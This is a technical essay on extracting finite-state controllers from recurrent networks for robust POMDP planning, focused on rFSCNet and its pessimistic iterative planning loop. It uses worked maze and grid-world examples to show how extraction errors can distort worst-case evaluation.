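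Someone recording how this network moves between clusters would see the same cluster lead sometimes to one cluster and sometimes to another. They would conclude that the machine is random, although the network is deterministic. rFSCNet's construction hides this inconsistency because it runs the network from only one vector per node. It therefore finds exactly one next node for each observation, even if other vectors in the cluster would lead to different nodes.

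Kolen's other argument uses a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" if the dot is on the right and "l" if it is on the left. This gives runs of r's followed by runs of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. To recognize the sequences from wheels of many different speeds, a machine must count the r's and compare them with the l's, and there is no limit to how many there could be. No finite automaton can do this, so describing the sequences takes a context-free grammar, a more powerful kind of rule system. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same wheels produce sequences that require a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

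This second argument is less worrying for policies. The complexity comes from pooling wheels of every speed, since a single wheel with two regions produces at most three different patterns. The POMDP also specifies the actions, so a person extracting a controller doesn't choose what counts as an output. They can still divide the memory badly, but then the controller acts differently from the network, which can be checked. The argument about diverging vectors doesn't have this weakness.

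Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that if a network performs a finite-state computation robustly, so that a little noise doesn't change the answer, it must organize its hidden vectors to mimic the states of the smallest deterministic machine for that computation. The vectors lie in separate regions that correspond to the machine's states, so the machine reflects structure in the network and is not imposed by the observer.

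The theorem shows that a correct division exists, but clustering may not find it. Suppose the maze network also corrects small disturbances by pulling its second number back to 0.1 or −0.1 at every step. It then stores the sign robustly, in two well-separated regions. k-means still merges them, because the irrelevant first number varies more than the second.

Rounding can add errors to some networks, but it can remove them from a network that has discrete memories. In *A Hybrid Gradient-Descent/Clustering Technique for Finite State Machine Induction* (1994), Das and Mozer assumed that the true state belongs to a finite set and that inaccurate weights have corrupted it with noise. Their system, DOLCE, clusters the states during training to recover the true one.

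The evidence is mixed on how often trained networks meet Casey's condition. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, showed that even arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce models of this general type to the power of finite automata. This supports Casey's argument, since a finite machine could then do whatever a network that has to tolerate noise does. But that machine might be enormous, and a network running on a computer doesn't face that kind of noise. Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, describe recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite automaton can process, by using the way their activations move over time.

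The grammar experiments of Koul and colleagues include a network that nearly meets the condition. Six of their seven networks classified every test string correctly, and with sixteen-unit QBNs the method recovered the minimal machine for all six. The seventh grammar accepts strings in which the difference between the numbers of 1s and 0s is a multiple of three, so three states are enough. Its network was 99% accurate, and the extracted machines had 11 and 12 states. Casey's theorem didn't apply because the network hadn't quite learned the three-state computation, and the extra states may well accurately describe what it had learned.

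These are also favorable tests, because researchers picked tasks with a small finite solution and trained the networks until they were almost always correct. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) argues that the way a network was trained biases any experiment that compares extraction methods. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) tests individual networks more directly by putting the recurrent neurons into a chosen state and then disturbing them with random noise, which is close to testing whether Casey's condition holds.

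For planning problems, this dispute is largely about the controller's size. A policy that acts for a limited number of steps always has an exact finite controller, a tree with one node for every possible history. Galesloot and colleagues mention unfolding the network into such a tree and then minimizing it, but the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible observations per step, 200 steps give about 10⁶⁰ histories. Neither Kolen's argument nor Casey's theorem shows whether nine nodes are enough to represent them for a given network.

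Kolen himself made an exception for engineers who want a finite machine and discard the network once they have it. In that case, it hardly matters what the network was doing. The exception applies to anyone who deploys the extracted controller. It only partly applies to rFSCNet, which keeps the network and trains it further on an environment chosen to make the controller perform badly.

### Misreading a machine that works

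Even an extracted machine that plays as well as the network can mislead people about how the network works. To study this, Danesh and colleagues looked for decision points, states where the next state depends on the observation. They went through the decision points one at a time, removing every branch except the most frequent, and kept the change if the score fell by no more than a set tolerance.

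After some simplification, one of their Pong machines, for example, had a single decision point, which it reached once per round and which led into one of three loops. The machine was branching on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. An attention map made this look like sensible tactics, because it showed that the choice depended on the area around the ball and the tips of the paddles. With only one loop left, the machine still got the maximum score of 21.

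In each of the seven Atari games, the machine could also be reduced to a fixed sequence of moves that did not depend on what was on the screen. Danesh and colleagues removed all 102 decision points from one Space Invaders machine without lowering its score of 1,820.

Koul and colleagues concluded from their minimal Pong machine that the policy reacted to each observation and didn't need memory. Danesh and colleagues later found that similar policies didn't need the observations. Both can be true in a deterministic game. If nearly every frame is different, a machine can look up the next move by either the frame or the time, and you can't tell from the recorded runs which one it uses.

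Minimization can then make the choice look like a finding about the policy. One Boxing machine from Danesh and colleagues had 1,274 states and no decision points. Minimization reduced it to 19 states, all of them decision points. The small diagram suggests that the policy responds to its opponent at every step, while the large one suggests that it ignores the opponent entirely. Neither shows what the network would do if the opponent moved differently, because that never happened in the recorded runs.

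Unnecessary branches make the Markov chain larger but don't change the controller's expected cost. They do matter to someone who wants to explain the policy or predict how it will behave elsewhere.

The method gave more sensible results on two control tasks with some randomness. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the pruned machine had four states and two decision points, and it switched direction mainly based on the pole's velocity. In Lunar Lander, pruning barely helped, and the two machines kept 184 and 230 decision points.

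In versions of the Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed through largely separate sets of states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that the discretization may be inadequate, or that the network may store many separate move sequences and match each new observation to the nearest one. In either case, a table built from one batch of episodes would lack many of the states that appear in the next.

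## How is the worst case of an extracted controller computed and used?

Once a controller has an action distribution and a next node for every observation, a planner can calculate a bound on the controller's worst-case cost over the uncertainty set. rFSCNet uses this calculation to decide which controller to keep and to choose the network's next training environment.

### A Markov chain with intervals

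The calculation starts from what Galesloot and colleagues call a robust Markov chain. This is the same chain of state-node pairs used for an ordinary POMDP, but with intervals in place of exact probabilities. On the aircraft problem, 13,552 states and nine nodes give 121,968 pairs.

The controller already fixes the actions, which leaves only nature with choices to make. The equation for the expected remaining cost therefore gains a maximum:

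$$V(s,n) = \sum_{a} \delta(a \mid n, O(s)) \Big[ C(s,a) + \max_{T(\cdot \mid s,a)} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s', n') \Big], \qquad n' = \eta(n, O(s))$$

This is the robust Bellman equation. The maximum runs over all probability distributions that stay inside the intervals and add up to 1.

With intervals, a simple procedure solves this inner maximization. It gives every successor the lower end of its interval, then adds as much of the remaining probability as the interval allows to the successor with the highest *V*, then to the next highest, until the probabilities sum to 1.

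To solve the whole equation, a computer starts from a guess, such as zero everywhere, and recalculates all the values until they stop changing. On the slippery floor, a step forward succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8. If the junction's value has already settled at 1 while the last corridor cell's value is still 0, nature picks 0.8, because the junction has the higher value, and the cell's new value is 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.8. From then on, the cell's value is higher than the junction's, so nature picks 0.5 and the cell's value rises to 2.4, 2.7, 2.85 and so on towards 3. The earlier cells end up at 5, 7 and 9, and the 9 at the start is the robust value.

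The process converges to a unique answer if the controller is certain to reach the goal eventually. The lower end of every interval must therefore be above zero. If nature could make every step fail, the agent would never leave the corridor and the expected cost would be infinite.

### Nature may choose again at every node

The equation has a separate maximum for every combination of state, action and node. Treating states and actions separately assumes (*s*, *a*)-rectangularity, which means that nature's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choice for any other. With two uncertain probabilities, the allowed combinations then form a rectangle.

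Rectangularity isn't always realistic. A real pilot might have one fixed level of responsiveness, but in the aircraft problem nature can choose 0.6 when the aircraft is in one position and 0.8 in the next. But without this assumption, nature's choices for different states would depend on each other, and the computer could no longer make them one at a time.

Treating the nodes separately goes further than the robust POMDP itself does, because its transition function *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) doesn't mention nodes. In the three grid worlds that Galesloot and colleagues use, for example, a move can carry the agent several cells instead of one, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4. Call this probability *p* for one particular state and action, and suppose a two-node controller takes that action in either node. The remaining costs might be as follows:

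| | Cost after a long move (probability *p*) | Cost after a single step (probability 1 − *p*) | Nature's choice of *p* | Expected remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | 10 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 |
| Node 2 | 3 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.5 |

The robust Bellman equation uses 6.4 for one node and 7.5 for the other. No single POMDP in the uncertainty set can produce both numbers, because the chance of a long move would have to depend on what the agent remembers.

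Galesloot and colleagues prove that the robust value calculated this way is never below the worst case in which all nodes share the same probabilities. Nature could still choose the same *p* at both nodes, so letting it choose different values cannot lower the worst-case cost. They therefore describe the robust value as a conservative upper bound.

To see how conservative it can be, suppose the controller is equally likely to be in either node when it reaches this state. The average cost is then 6.95 if nature chooses separately for each node, but at most 6.2 if it must choose the same *p* for both. A planner who needs a cost below 7 can safely accept the controller, but one who needs a cost below 6.5 would reject it even though it meets that requirement in every POMDP in the set.

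This inaccuracy is accepted for computational reasons. A shared *p* would link the equations for the two nodes, and Galesloot and colleagues write in their 2024 version that it is unclear how to impose such a constraint on the inner maximization.

### What kind of opponent is this?

Whether the bound is too high also depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a delivery drone that may drift off course. If a dented blade causes the drift, its probability is unknown but fixed, whereas if wind causes it, the probability can change during the flight. The paper calls the extent to which nature's earlier choices restrict its later ones "stickiness", which is full for the blade and zero for the wind.

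Some cases fall in between. For example, a city might try different positions for the monitors in its no-fly zones before settling on one, so the drone's chance of being detected can change during the trial period but not afterwards.

In a fully observable problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, full and zero stickiness give the same value. The agent can play optimally without memory, so it behaves the same way every time it returns to a state, and nature gains nothing by changing its choice. An agent with memory may behave differently on the second visit, so nature may gain by changing its choice too.

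Bovy and colleagues construct a small robust POMDP in which the agent's best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if nature's choices are fixed and 65½ if they can change. The order of moves makes a larger difference in another of their examples, where the agent can guarantee 150 if nature has to choose before seeing the agent's action, but only 30 if nature sees it first. The second example isn't rectangular, since one unknown probability affects the results of both actions, so it doesn't show that rFSCNet's benchmarks would be equally sensitive. However, Bovy and colleagues show that the order can still matter under a form of rectangularity.

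In the robust Markov chain, an opponent called nature knows the current state and node and can choose new probabilities at every step. Galesloot and colleagues prove that varying the probabilities over time doesn't help nature, as long as its choices can depend on the node. The controller always behaves the same way at a given pair of state and node, so nature can keep one choice for each pair and action.

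The robust value is therefore exact for wind that can change with the controller's memory. For a dented blade, it is still a valid bound but may be too high.

Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, find a similar simplification when the observation probabilities are wrong, for instance because a sensor has degraded. If nature's choices aren't sticky and the policy is a finite-state controller, they only need to consider errors that depend on the current node rather than the whole history, which makes the problem tractable.

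In a hidden-model POMDP, one member of a family of POMDPs is chosen at the start and stays fixed. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) presents a method that evaluates a controller on such a family to find the members where it performs worst. Each member is a complete POMDP, so it can represent a pilot who is equally responsive everywhere, and the worst case is always an environment that the planner considered possible. However, the planner has to describe the uncertainty as a finite list of POMDPs.

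These differences make it harder to compare algorithms. Bovy and colleagues classify SCP, the solver that rFSCNet competes with, as a method that assumes full stickiness and has nature choose first. Galesloot and colleagues report robust values for both algorithms' controllers. If they used the robust Markov chain for both, they tested SCP's controllers against a stronger opponent than SCP assumes. This might explain some of SCP's disadvantage, but it is hard to say how much.

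In *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025) focus on policy evaluation, which requires finding the strategy for nature that hurts the policy most. This is computationally challenging. Their method turns the task into an equivalent Markov decision process, a planning problem without hidden states.

Krale and colleagues also constructed three benchmarks on which planners can't find the best policy if they consider only simple strategies for nature. These would be a demanding test for rFSCNet because it trains its network on one fixed POMDP at a time, which amounts to a very simple strategy where nature's probabilities never depend on what has happened so far.

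### Selecting one pessimistic instance

To train on a single POMDP, rFSCNet needs one set of probabilities that doesn't depend on the node. Galesloot and colleagues obtain it by taking the values *V* from the robust Bellman equation and solving a linear program, an optimization problem in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

$$\max_{\hat T} \; \sum_{s,a,n,s'} \hat T(s' \mid s,a)\; \delta(a \mid n, O(s))\; V\big(s', \eta(n, O(s))\big)$$

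The probabilities in T̂ must lie in their intervals and add up to 1 for every state and action. The resulting POMDP is the pessimistic instance. Because of rectangularity, the program splits into a separate small problem for each state and action, or 67,760 problems for the aircraft.

In the grid-world example, the sum over the two nodes is

$$p\,(10 + 3) + (1-p)\,(4 + 8) = 12 + p$$

The solution is therefore *p* = 0.4. Node 1 still has an expected remaining cost of 6.4, but the cost for node 2 falls from 7.5 to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.0, for a total of 12.4. Choosing *p* = 0.1 would have given 4.6 and 7.5, for a slightly lower total of 12.1.

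Galesloot and colleagues describe the program as a heuristic, and the example shows how it can go wrong. The sum weights both nodes equally, however often the controller is in each. Suppose the controller is in node 2 on nine out of ten visits to this state. The average cost is then 0.1 × 6.4 + 0.9 × 6.0 = 6.04 with *p* = 0.4, and 0.1 × 4.6 + 0.9 × 7.5 = 7.21 with *p* = 0.1. The program's solution is still *p* = 0.4, which is now the best value in the interval for the agent. As written, the sum also includes state-node combinations that the controller never reaches.

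Weighting each pair by how often the controller visits it would be an improvement, but it would require solving more than a single linear program, because the number of visits depends on the transition probabilities that the program is supposed to find.

The values *V* also introduce error because they are computed as if nature will keep choosing separately for each node after this step. The pessimistic instance doesn't allow this, so some successors look worse than they will be.

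There is a cheap way to check the result. The pessimistic instance belongs to the uncertainty set, so the controller's cost in that instance can't exceed its true worst case over the set. Writing 𝒱 for the robust value from the chain, this gives

$$J^{\pi}_{\hat T} \;\le\; \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J^{\pi}_{T} \;\le\; \mathcal{V}$$

A planner can calculate both ends. If they are close, the instance is almost as bad for the controller as any POMDP in the set. A wide gap means that either the bound is very conservative or the instance is a poor choice.

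### The planning loop

Galesloot and colleagues call their general approach pessimistic iterative planning. It alternates between finding a good controller for the current POMDP and finding a POMDP that is bad for the current controller. Planners can use any method that produces finite-state controllers, and rFSCNet is the version that uses a recurrent network. The 2024 version normally starts with a POMDP from the middle of the uncertainty set. Each round then goes as follows:

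1. Compute a supervision policy for the current POMDP.
2. Simulate this policy and record the histories and its actions.
3. Train the network to choose the same actions given the same histories.
4. Extract a finite-state controller from the network.
5. Calculate the controller's robust value, and save the controller if it is the best so far.
6. Solve the linear program to get a new pessimistic instance, and return to step 1.

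The network keeps its weights from one round to the next. The loop ends when the robust value reaches a target or after a maximum number of rounds (50 in the experiments). Because the linear program uses the controller's tables, an extraction error in step 4 can change the POMDP that the network trains on in the next round.

Each round needs a new supervision policy, so Galesloot and colleagues use fast approximations. One is QMDP, which begins by solving the problem as if the agent could see the true state. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the expected cost of taking action *a* in state *s* and then acting optimally with full sight. QMDP averages these costs over the agent's current belief,

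$$Q_{\mathrm{MDP}}(b,a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, Q^{*}(s,a)$$

and chooses the action with the lowest average. It implicitly assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after one step, so it never takes an action just to gain information.

Suppose the sign in the non-slippery maze is dark, and the agent can light it at a cost of 1. QMDP calculates a cost of 6 for lighting the sign first, but only 5 for walking on without light, because it assumes that the agent will know where the exit is anyway. The agent therefore walks on, has to guess at the junction, and incurs an average cost of 10 instead of 6.

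The alternative is the fast-informed bound, which takes the next observation into account. It calculates a cost α for each state and action:

$$\alpha^{a}(s) = C(s,a) + \sum_{z} \min_{a'} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,[O(s') = z]\;\alpha^{a'}(s')$$

As with QMDP, the policy then averages these costs over its belief. But here, if an action can lead to several states that look the same, the agent must choose one next action for all of them, which makes the estimate more realistic than QMDP's. Each calculation still starts from a known state *s*, so it only captures uncertainty that arises in the latest step. In the dark maze, every step from a known state has only one possible result, so the fast-informed bound makes the same mistake as QMDP.

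The two policies also performed similarly in the 2024 version's experiments. With a quantized bottleneck network, the median robust cost on Intercept was 79.71 with QMDP and 79.51 with the fast-informed bound. On Avoid, the costs were 20.19 and 19.43.

Galesloot and colleagues suggest that QMDP's weakness could explain why rFSCNet performs worst on Intercept, where the agent needs to gather information. A network trained to imitate QMDP is unlikely to learn to gather information, because QMDP never acts to do so. A more capable planner could provide the supervision, but it would probably make each round slower.

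### What the loop guarantees

Each round's robust value is a sound bound on the cost of that round's controller, even if the extraction was poor, as long as the real probabilities lie in their intervals.

However, nothing guarantees that the next controller will be better. In 2024, Galesloot and colleagues argued that the loop would converge to a local optimum if every new controller improved on the last and every new POMDP accurately represented the worst case. They acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee the improvement with a recurrent network. In the 2025 version, they drop the convergence argument and call a formal guarantee an open problem.

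Bovy and colleagues prove that a robust POMDP with a fixed number of steps has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither the agent nor nature gains by deviating. It is still unknown whether one exists for discounted problems without a time limit. Even if an equilibrium exists, the agent and nature may never reach it by taking turns responding to each other.

The loop can cycle between the same policies, as a modified maze shows. In this version there is no sign, and the exit is randomly set to up or down during the first step, with a probability of "up" between 0.1 and 0.9. If the controller always turns up, the worst-case probability is 0.1, and the expected cost is 4 for the walk plus 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 11 = 10 for the turn, or 14 in total. The supervision policy for this POMDP always turns down. Once the network has learned to do the same, the worst-case probability becomes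 0.9, and the supervision policy turns up again.

The bound of 14 is correct each time, but a controller that tosses a coin at the junction has an expected cost of 10 whatever nature does. The network doesn't learn this from either supervision policy, because both always choose one definite action. rFSCNet might still find something close to it by luck, since the network's action probabilities have to pass through fifty-fifty as they shift from "up" to "down". If the algorithm extracts a controller near that point, it will save that controller as the best so far.

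Although the loop can't guarantee an optimal controller, a planner can calculate a bound on how far the result is from the optimum. Galesloot and colleagues use the best robust cost for an agent that can see the true state, which no controller for the partially observable problem can beat. On Avoid, rFSCNet's median cost of 18.29 is about 1.3% above this lower bound of 18.05. On the aircraft problem, the median of 103.91 is about 10% above the bound of 94.24. On Intercept, the median is just under three times the bound of 16.99, but this gap is weak evidence about the controller's quality because being able to see the other robot makes the problem much easier. Krale and colleagues adapted two established POMDP bounds to robust POMDPs for the same purpose.

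The experiments also give some indication of whether the pessimistic instances are worth the trouble. In the 2024 version, one comparison trained the network on the same POMDP throughout, taken from the middle of the uncertainty set. These are the median robust costs over 20 runs, with QMDP and a quantized bottleneck network in both cases:

| | Pessimistic instances | Fixed POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 102.95 | 105.91 |
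| Avoid | 20.19 | 18.83 |
| Evade | 37.96 | 36.64 |
| Intercept | 79.71 | 110.47 |

The pessimistic instances helped on two problems, by a wide margin on Intercept, and made the results slightly worse on the other two. The 2025 experiments used k-means++ and compared rFSCNet with four simpler ways of choosing the POMDP, including picking a new one at random in every round. rFSCNet had the best median on the aircraft problem and Intercept. On Avoid, it was slightly worse than training on a POMDP built from the upper ends of the intervals, which Galesloot and colleagues think happened to be close to the worst case. On Evade, some of the simpler methods did better, perhaps because the uncertainty hardly matters there. Changing the POMDP in every round also changes what the network has to learn, and on Intercept Galesloot and colleagues found this harder than learning from a single fixed POMDP.

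## How does a faulty controller produce an uninformative worst case?

In their discussion, Galesloot and colleagues warn that a faulty extraction gives an uninformative robust value, and therefore an unhelpful pessimistic instance. They don't test this effect in isolation, but the reasoning can easily be reconstructed. Nature picks the environment that is worst for the controller, and the loop then trains the network on it. If the controller and the network behave differently, the network may already handle that environment well.

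### A network that remembers and a controller that forgets

In an example maze, the goal is on the right with probability *p* and on the left otherwise. The planner is given only the range of *p*, which is 0.2 to 0.8. A sign at the start shows which side the goal is on. The total penalty for reaching the goal is 5 if it is on the left and 10 if it is on the right, where the path is longer. A wrong turn raises the total to 30.

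The network stores the sign's direction and always turns correctly, so its expected cost is 5(1 − *p*) + 10*p* = 5 + 5*p*. The extracted controller does not store the direction, because the clustering merged the vectors for "left" and "right". The training data came from *p* = 0.8, so four out of five merged vectors stored "right". Their center is therefore closer to the "right" vectors, and the controller always turns right. Its expected cost is 10*p* + 30(1 − *p*) = 30 − 20*p*.

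| | Cost at *p* = 0.2 | Cost at *p* = 0.8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 | 9 | 9, at *p* = 0.8 |
| Controller | 26 | 14 | 26, at *p* = 0.2 |

The calculated worst case is 26, almost three times the network's true worst case. The pessimistic instance has *p* = 0.2, the environment where the network performs best.

The robust evaluation is correct for this controller. The bound is exact because the only uncertain probability applies at the start, when the controller is always in its initial node, and the linear program finds the right answer. The robust value and the controller's cost in the pessimistic instance are both 26. Comparing them can't reveal that the controller is faulty, because both values are computed from it.

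The controller's cost can be split into the network's cost and the cost of the copying error:

$$\underbrace{30 - 20p}_{\text{controller}} \;=\; \underbrace{5 + 5p}_{\text{network}} \;+\; \underbrace{25(1-p)}_{\text{copying error}}$$

Raising *p* makes the problem harder for the network, but it reduces the copying error five times as fast. Nature maximizes the sum of the two, so it chooses the lowest *p* it can.

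### How bad does the copying have to be?

A small copying error doesn't have this effect. Suppose the controller loses the sign in only a fraction *f* of episodes, perhaps after an unusual observation in the corridor, and turns right in those episodes. Otherwise it acts like the network. Its cost is then 5 + 5*p* + 25*f*(1 − *p*), which rises with *p* if *f* is below 0.2 and falls if *f* is above 0.2.

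| Fraction of episodes in which the sign is lost | Cost at *p* = 0.2 | Cost at *p* = 0.8 | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 8 | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 10 | no preference |
| 0.5 | 16 | 11.5 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 26 | 14 | 0.2 |

At *f* = 0.1, the robust value is only slightly too high for the network, and the pessimistic instance is still correct. Above 0.2, the pessimistic instance is at the opposite end of the interval. This threshold depends on the costs in the example, but in any problem the network's weaknesses and the copying errors both affect which instance is selected as the worst case.

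There is also a general bound. If the costs of the network and the controller differ by at most ε in every environment in the uncertainty set, then

$$\Big|\, \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J^{\text{network}}_{T} - \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}} J^{\text{controller}}_{T} \Big| \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

In the controller's worst environment, the network's cost is then at most 2ε below the network's own worst case. A small ε therefore makes both the robust value and the worst environment informative.

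The condition "in every environment" is hard to check. Testing the always-right controller only at *p* = 0.8, where the network was trained, would show a difference of 5, but at *p* = 0.2 the difference is 20. The worst case is taken over all allowed environments, so it can fall where the copy is worst, and such environments may be rare or absent in the data used to check the copy.

### What happens in the next round

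rFSCNet now trains the network on the instance with *p* = 0.2. The supervision policy follows the sign, as it did before. In 256 simulations, the goal is on the left about 205 times and on the right about 51 times. The network already turns correctly in both cases, so its training loss is close to zero and its weights barely change. The mistake occurred in the clustering, which the training loss doesn't measure.

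The next extraction may therefore fail for the same reason. In the earlier example, the network's first number alternates between 0.9 and −0.9, and its second stores the sign as 0.1 or −0.1. With *p* = 0.2 and two clusters, the average squared distance is 0.81 if the clusters separate the signs and 0.0064 if they separate the values of the first number. k-means still produces the wrong division, whose average squared distance is now about 127 times smaller.

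Most of the merged vectors now store "left", so the new controller always turns left. Its cost is 5(1 − *p*) + 30*p* = 5 + 25*p*, which reaches its worst case of 25 at *p* = 0.8. That environment is also the worst one for the network, but the loop returned to it only by accident.

A network that already follows the sign perfectly cannot improve by training at any value of *p*, so the faulty controllers only waste rounds. These rounds can be slow. In their 2024 version, Galesloot and colleagues report that rFSCNet spends most of its running time on robust evaluation, which typically takes longer for worse policies. Faulty controllers do more harm if the network has a weakness of its own. For example, if it sometimes misreads the sign for "right", training at *p* = 0.2 includes only a quarter as many relevant episodes as training at *p* = 0.8.

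The wrong instance can also make the network worse. Suppose the sign is correct only 80% of the time. A policy that follows the sign has an expected cost of 14 if the goal is on the right and 10 if the goal is on the left. Its worst case is 13.2, at *p* = 0.8. Following the sign is the best policy for that environment, so with a faithful controller the loop would keep this policy.

A controller that always turns right sends the loop to *p* = 0.2 instead, where the goal is usually on the left and even a sign for "right" only makes the two sides equally likely. Turning left then has an expected cost of 17.5, compared with 20 for turning right. The supervision policy therefore turns left regardless of the sign, and the network learns to do the same. The network's worst case rises from 13.2 to 25.

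Further training can undo this damage. A controller that always turns left needs no memory, so the next extraction can copy the network exactly. That controller's worst case is *p* = 0.8, where the supervision policy trains the network to follow the sign again. If the extraction after that loses the sign, the cycle repeats. rFSCNet saves the best controller it finds, which has a worst case of 25, even though the network has a policy with a value of 13.2 in every other round.

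One successful extraction in any of those rounds would save the better policy. If one extraction in ten succeeded at random, at least one of 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed. But failures caused by how the network stores its memory aren't random in this way, and can recur every time.

The cycle also depends on rFSCNet using only its latest data. In the robust version of Lexpop, Hudák and colleagues keep every worst-case POMDP in a buffer and train on all of them. If the buffer holds *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8 in equal shares, the goal is on the right half the time, and following the sign is again the best policy. The unhelpful environment still makes up half the training data, but the network no longer learns to ignore the sign.

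### The error can also hide a weakness

In the maze, the controller's robust value is too high for the network. It can also be too low, which is more dangerous for anyone who wants to use the network.

Suppose the network's memory of the sign fades by a tenth at every step. At first, the final layer scores the correct turn five points above the wrong one, so the softmax function gives the wrong turn a probability of 0.7%. A corridor of fifteen cells takes 30 steps on average if each attempt to move succeeds half the time. After 30 steps, about 4% of the lead is left, and the probability of a wrong turn has risen to 45%.

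Now suppose the clustering correctly separates the two signs. At every step, the controller replaces the fading memory with the center of its cluster. If this center gives the correct turn a lead of four points, the lead shrinks to 3.6 in the next update, and the replacement then restores it to four. The controller therefore turns the wrong way about 3% of the time, however long the walk is.

If nature makes the floor more slippery, the network can now do much worse, while the controller mostly just takes a longer walk. Extraction left the network's memory fault out of the controller, so the controller's robust value underestimates how bad the network's worst case is.

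In both examples, the robust value is a guarantee for the controller. Without a limit on how much the controller and the network can differ across the whole uncertainty set, it is neither an upper nor a lower bound for the network. Even if the robust value is close to the network's true worst case, the instance may not be useful, because different weaknesses can produce similar values.

### Extra nodes can change the instance too

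A faulty controller can also produce an uninformative worst-case instance because the linear program in rFSCNet weights all nodes equally. This is an interpretation of the formula, and Galesloot and colleagues don't report observing it.

In the earlier grid-world example, the remaining costs after a long move and a single step were (10, 4) for one node and (3, 8) for the other. From the interval 0.1 to 0.4, the program chose *p* = 0.4 as the probability of a long move. Adding one more node can reverse this:

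| Nodes included in the sum | Sum to maximize | Chosen *p* |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) and (3, 8) | 12 + *p* | 0.4 |
| the same two, plus a spurious node (2, 12) | 24 − 9*p* | 0.1 |
| the same two, plus a copy of (3, 8) | 20 − 4*p* | 0.1 |

Suppose the controller never enters the spurious node in this state. rFSCNet deletes nodes that the controller can't reach at all, but it keeps this one if the controller uses it in another state. The node's values then affect nature's choice in this state, even though the controller never uses the node here.

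If the controller is in the first node on nine out of ten visits, its average cost is 6.36 at *p* = 0.4 and 4.89 at *p* = 0.1. The spurious node has therefore caused the program to choose *p* = 0.1, the best value for the agent.

The last row involves no copying error. Splitting a node into two identical copies leaves the controller's behavior unchanged but doubles that node's weight in the sum. Extra clusters preserved the sign in the corridor example, but they can therefore also distort the choice of instance.

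There is little sign that this causes serious harm in practice. When Galesloot and colleagues varied the memory limit from three nodes to sixteen, rFSCNet's median robust cost on Evade stayed between 37.96 and 38.69, and was similarly steady on the aircraft problem. However, these are the best results from up to 50 rounds, so many of the other rounds could have produced poor instances.

Unlike a forgotten sign, a spurious node that the controller never enters in this state doesn't affect the robust value, because only situations the controller can reach count towards it. Comparing the robust value with the controller's cost in the instance can therefore reveal the bad choice. Hudák and colleagues avoid the problem because they pick the worst member of a finite family and don't need a linear program to construct an instance.

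### Is there evidence of this in the experiments?

The choice of extraction method clearly affects rFSCNet's results. These are the median robust costs in the 2024 version, with QMDP as the supervision policy in every case:

| | k-means++ | QRNN | QBN, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 18.51 | 19.90 | 20.19 |
| Intercept | 56.20 | 66.00 | 79.71 |

A poor extraction can raise these costs by copying a good network badly, or by selecting unhelpful environments and so producing a worse network. The medians combine both effects. The QRNN also changes how the network is trained, so the cleanest comparison is between k-means++ and the post hoc QBN.

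Comparing runs that use pessimistic instances with runs on a fixed POMDP partly tests whether misdirection by a faulty controller matters. The controller can't misdirect training on a fixed POMDP, because the environment never changes. If misdirection matters, a poor extraction should therefore harm the runs with pessimistic instances more.

The results on Avoid fit this prediction. With a QBN, the pessimistic instances did worse than the fixed POMDP, whose median was 18.83. With k-means++, their median was 18.51, slightly better than the fixed POMDP with a QBN. But Galesloot and colleagues don't list a fixed run with k-means++ alongside these figures, and the fixed POMDP might have improved just as much. On Evade, k-means++ made little difference. The pessimistic instances had a median of 37.61, still worse than the fixed POMDP's 36.64 with a QBN.

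Hudák and colleagues note that runs with different extraction methods in the Lexpop experiments may train on different sets of POMDPs, because the extracted controllers determine which worst cases enter the buffer.

They also provide the best evidence that an imperfect controller can still choose useful environments. On a drone-navigation family with 3,200 members, they compared training on the controller's worst cases with training on randomly chosen members. Random selection made training unstable and left a very large gap between the network's estimated value and the controller's robust value, whichever extraction method they used. Training on the worst cases was more stable, narrowed the gap and gave a considerably better robust value.

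This result doesn't prove that the selected environments were the worst ones for the network. They only had to be more useful than random ones, and most of the 3,200 environments in the family may be too easy to teach the network much. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that every extraction error ruins the selection. It fits the maze example, where the instance stayed correct until the controller lost the sign in more than a fifth of episodes.

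### When the controller's worst case is the right one

Galesloot and colleagues could reply that their stated goal is to find a finite-state controller with the lowest possible robust value, not to find the network's worst case, and that the network is a means to that goal. If someone deploys the controller that always turns right, its expected cost will be 26 when *p* = 0.2. A planner who needs a cost below 10 should reject that controller, even though the network would meet the requirement. The same applies to Lexpop, whose final product is also a verified controller.

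This reply is correct about the robust value if someone deploys the controller, because it then doesn't matter whether the defects came from the network or from the clustering. But it doesn't help anyone who deploys the network or wants to explain its behavior.

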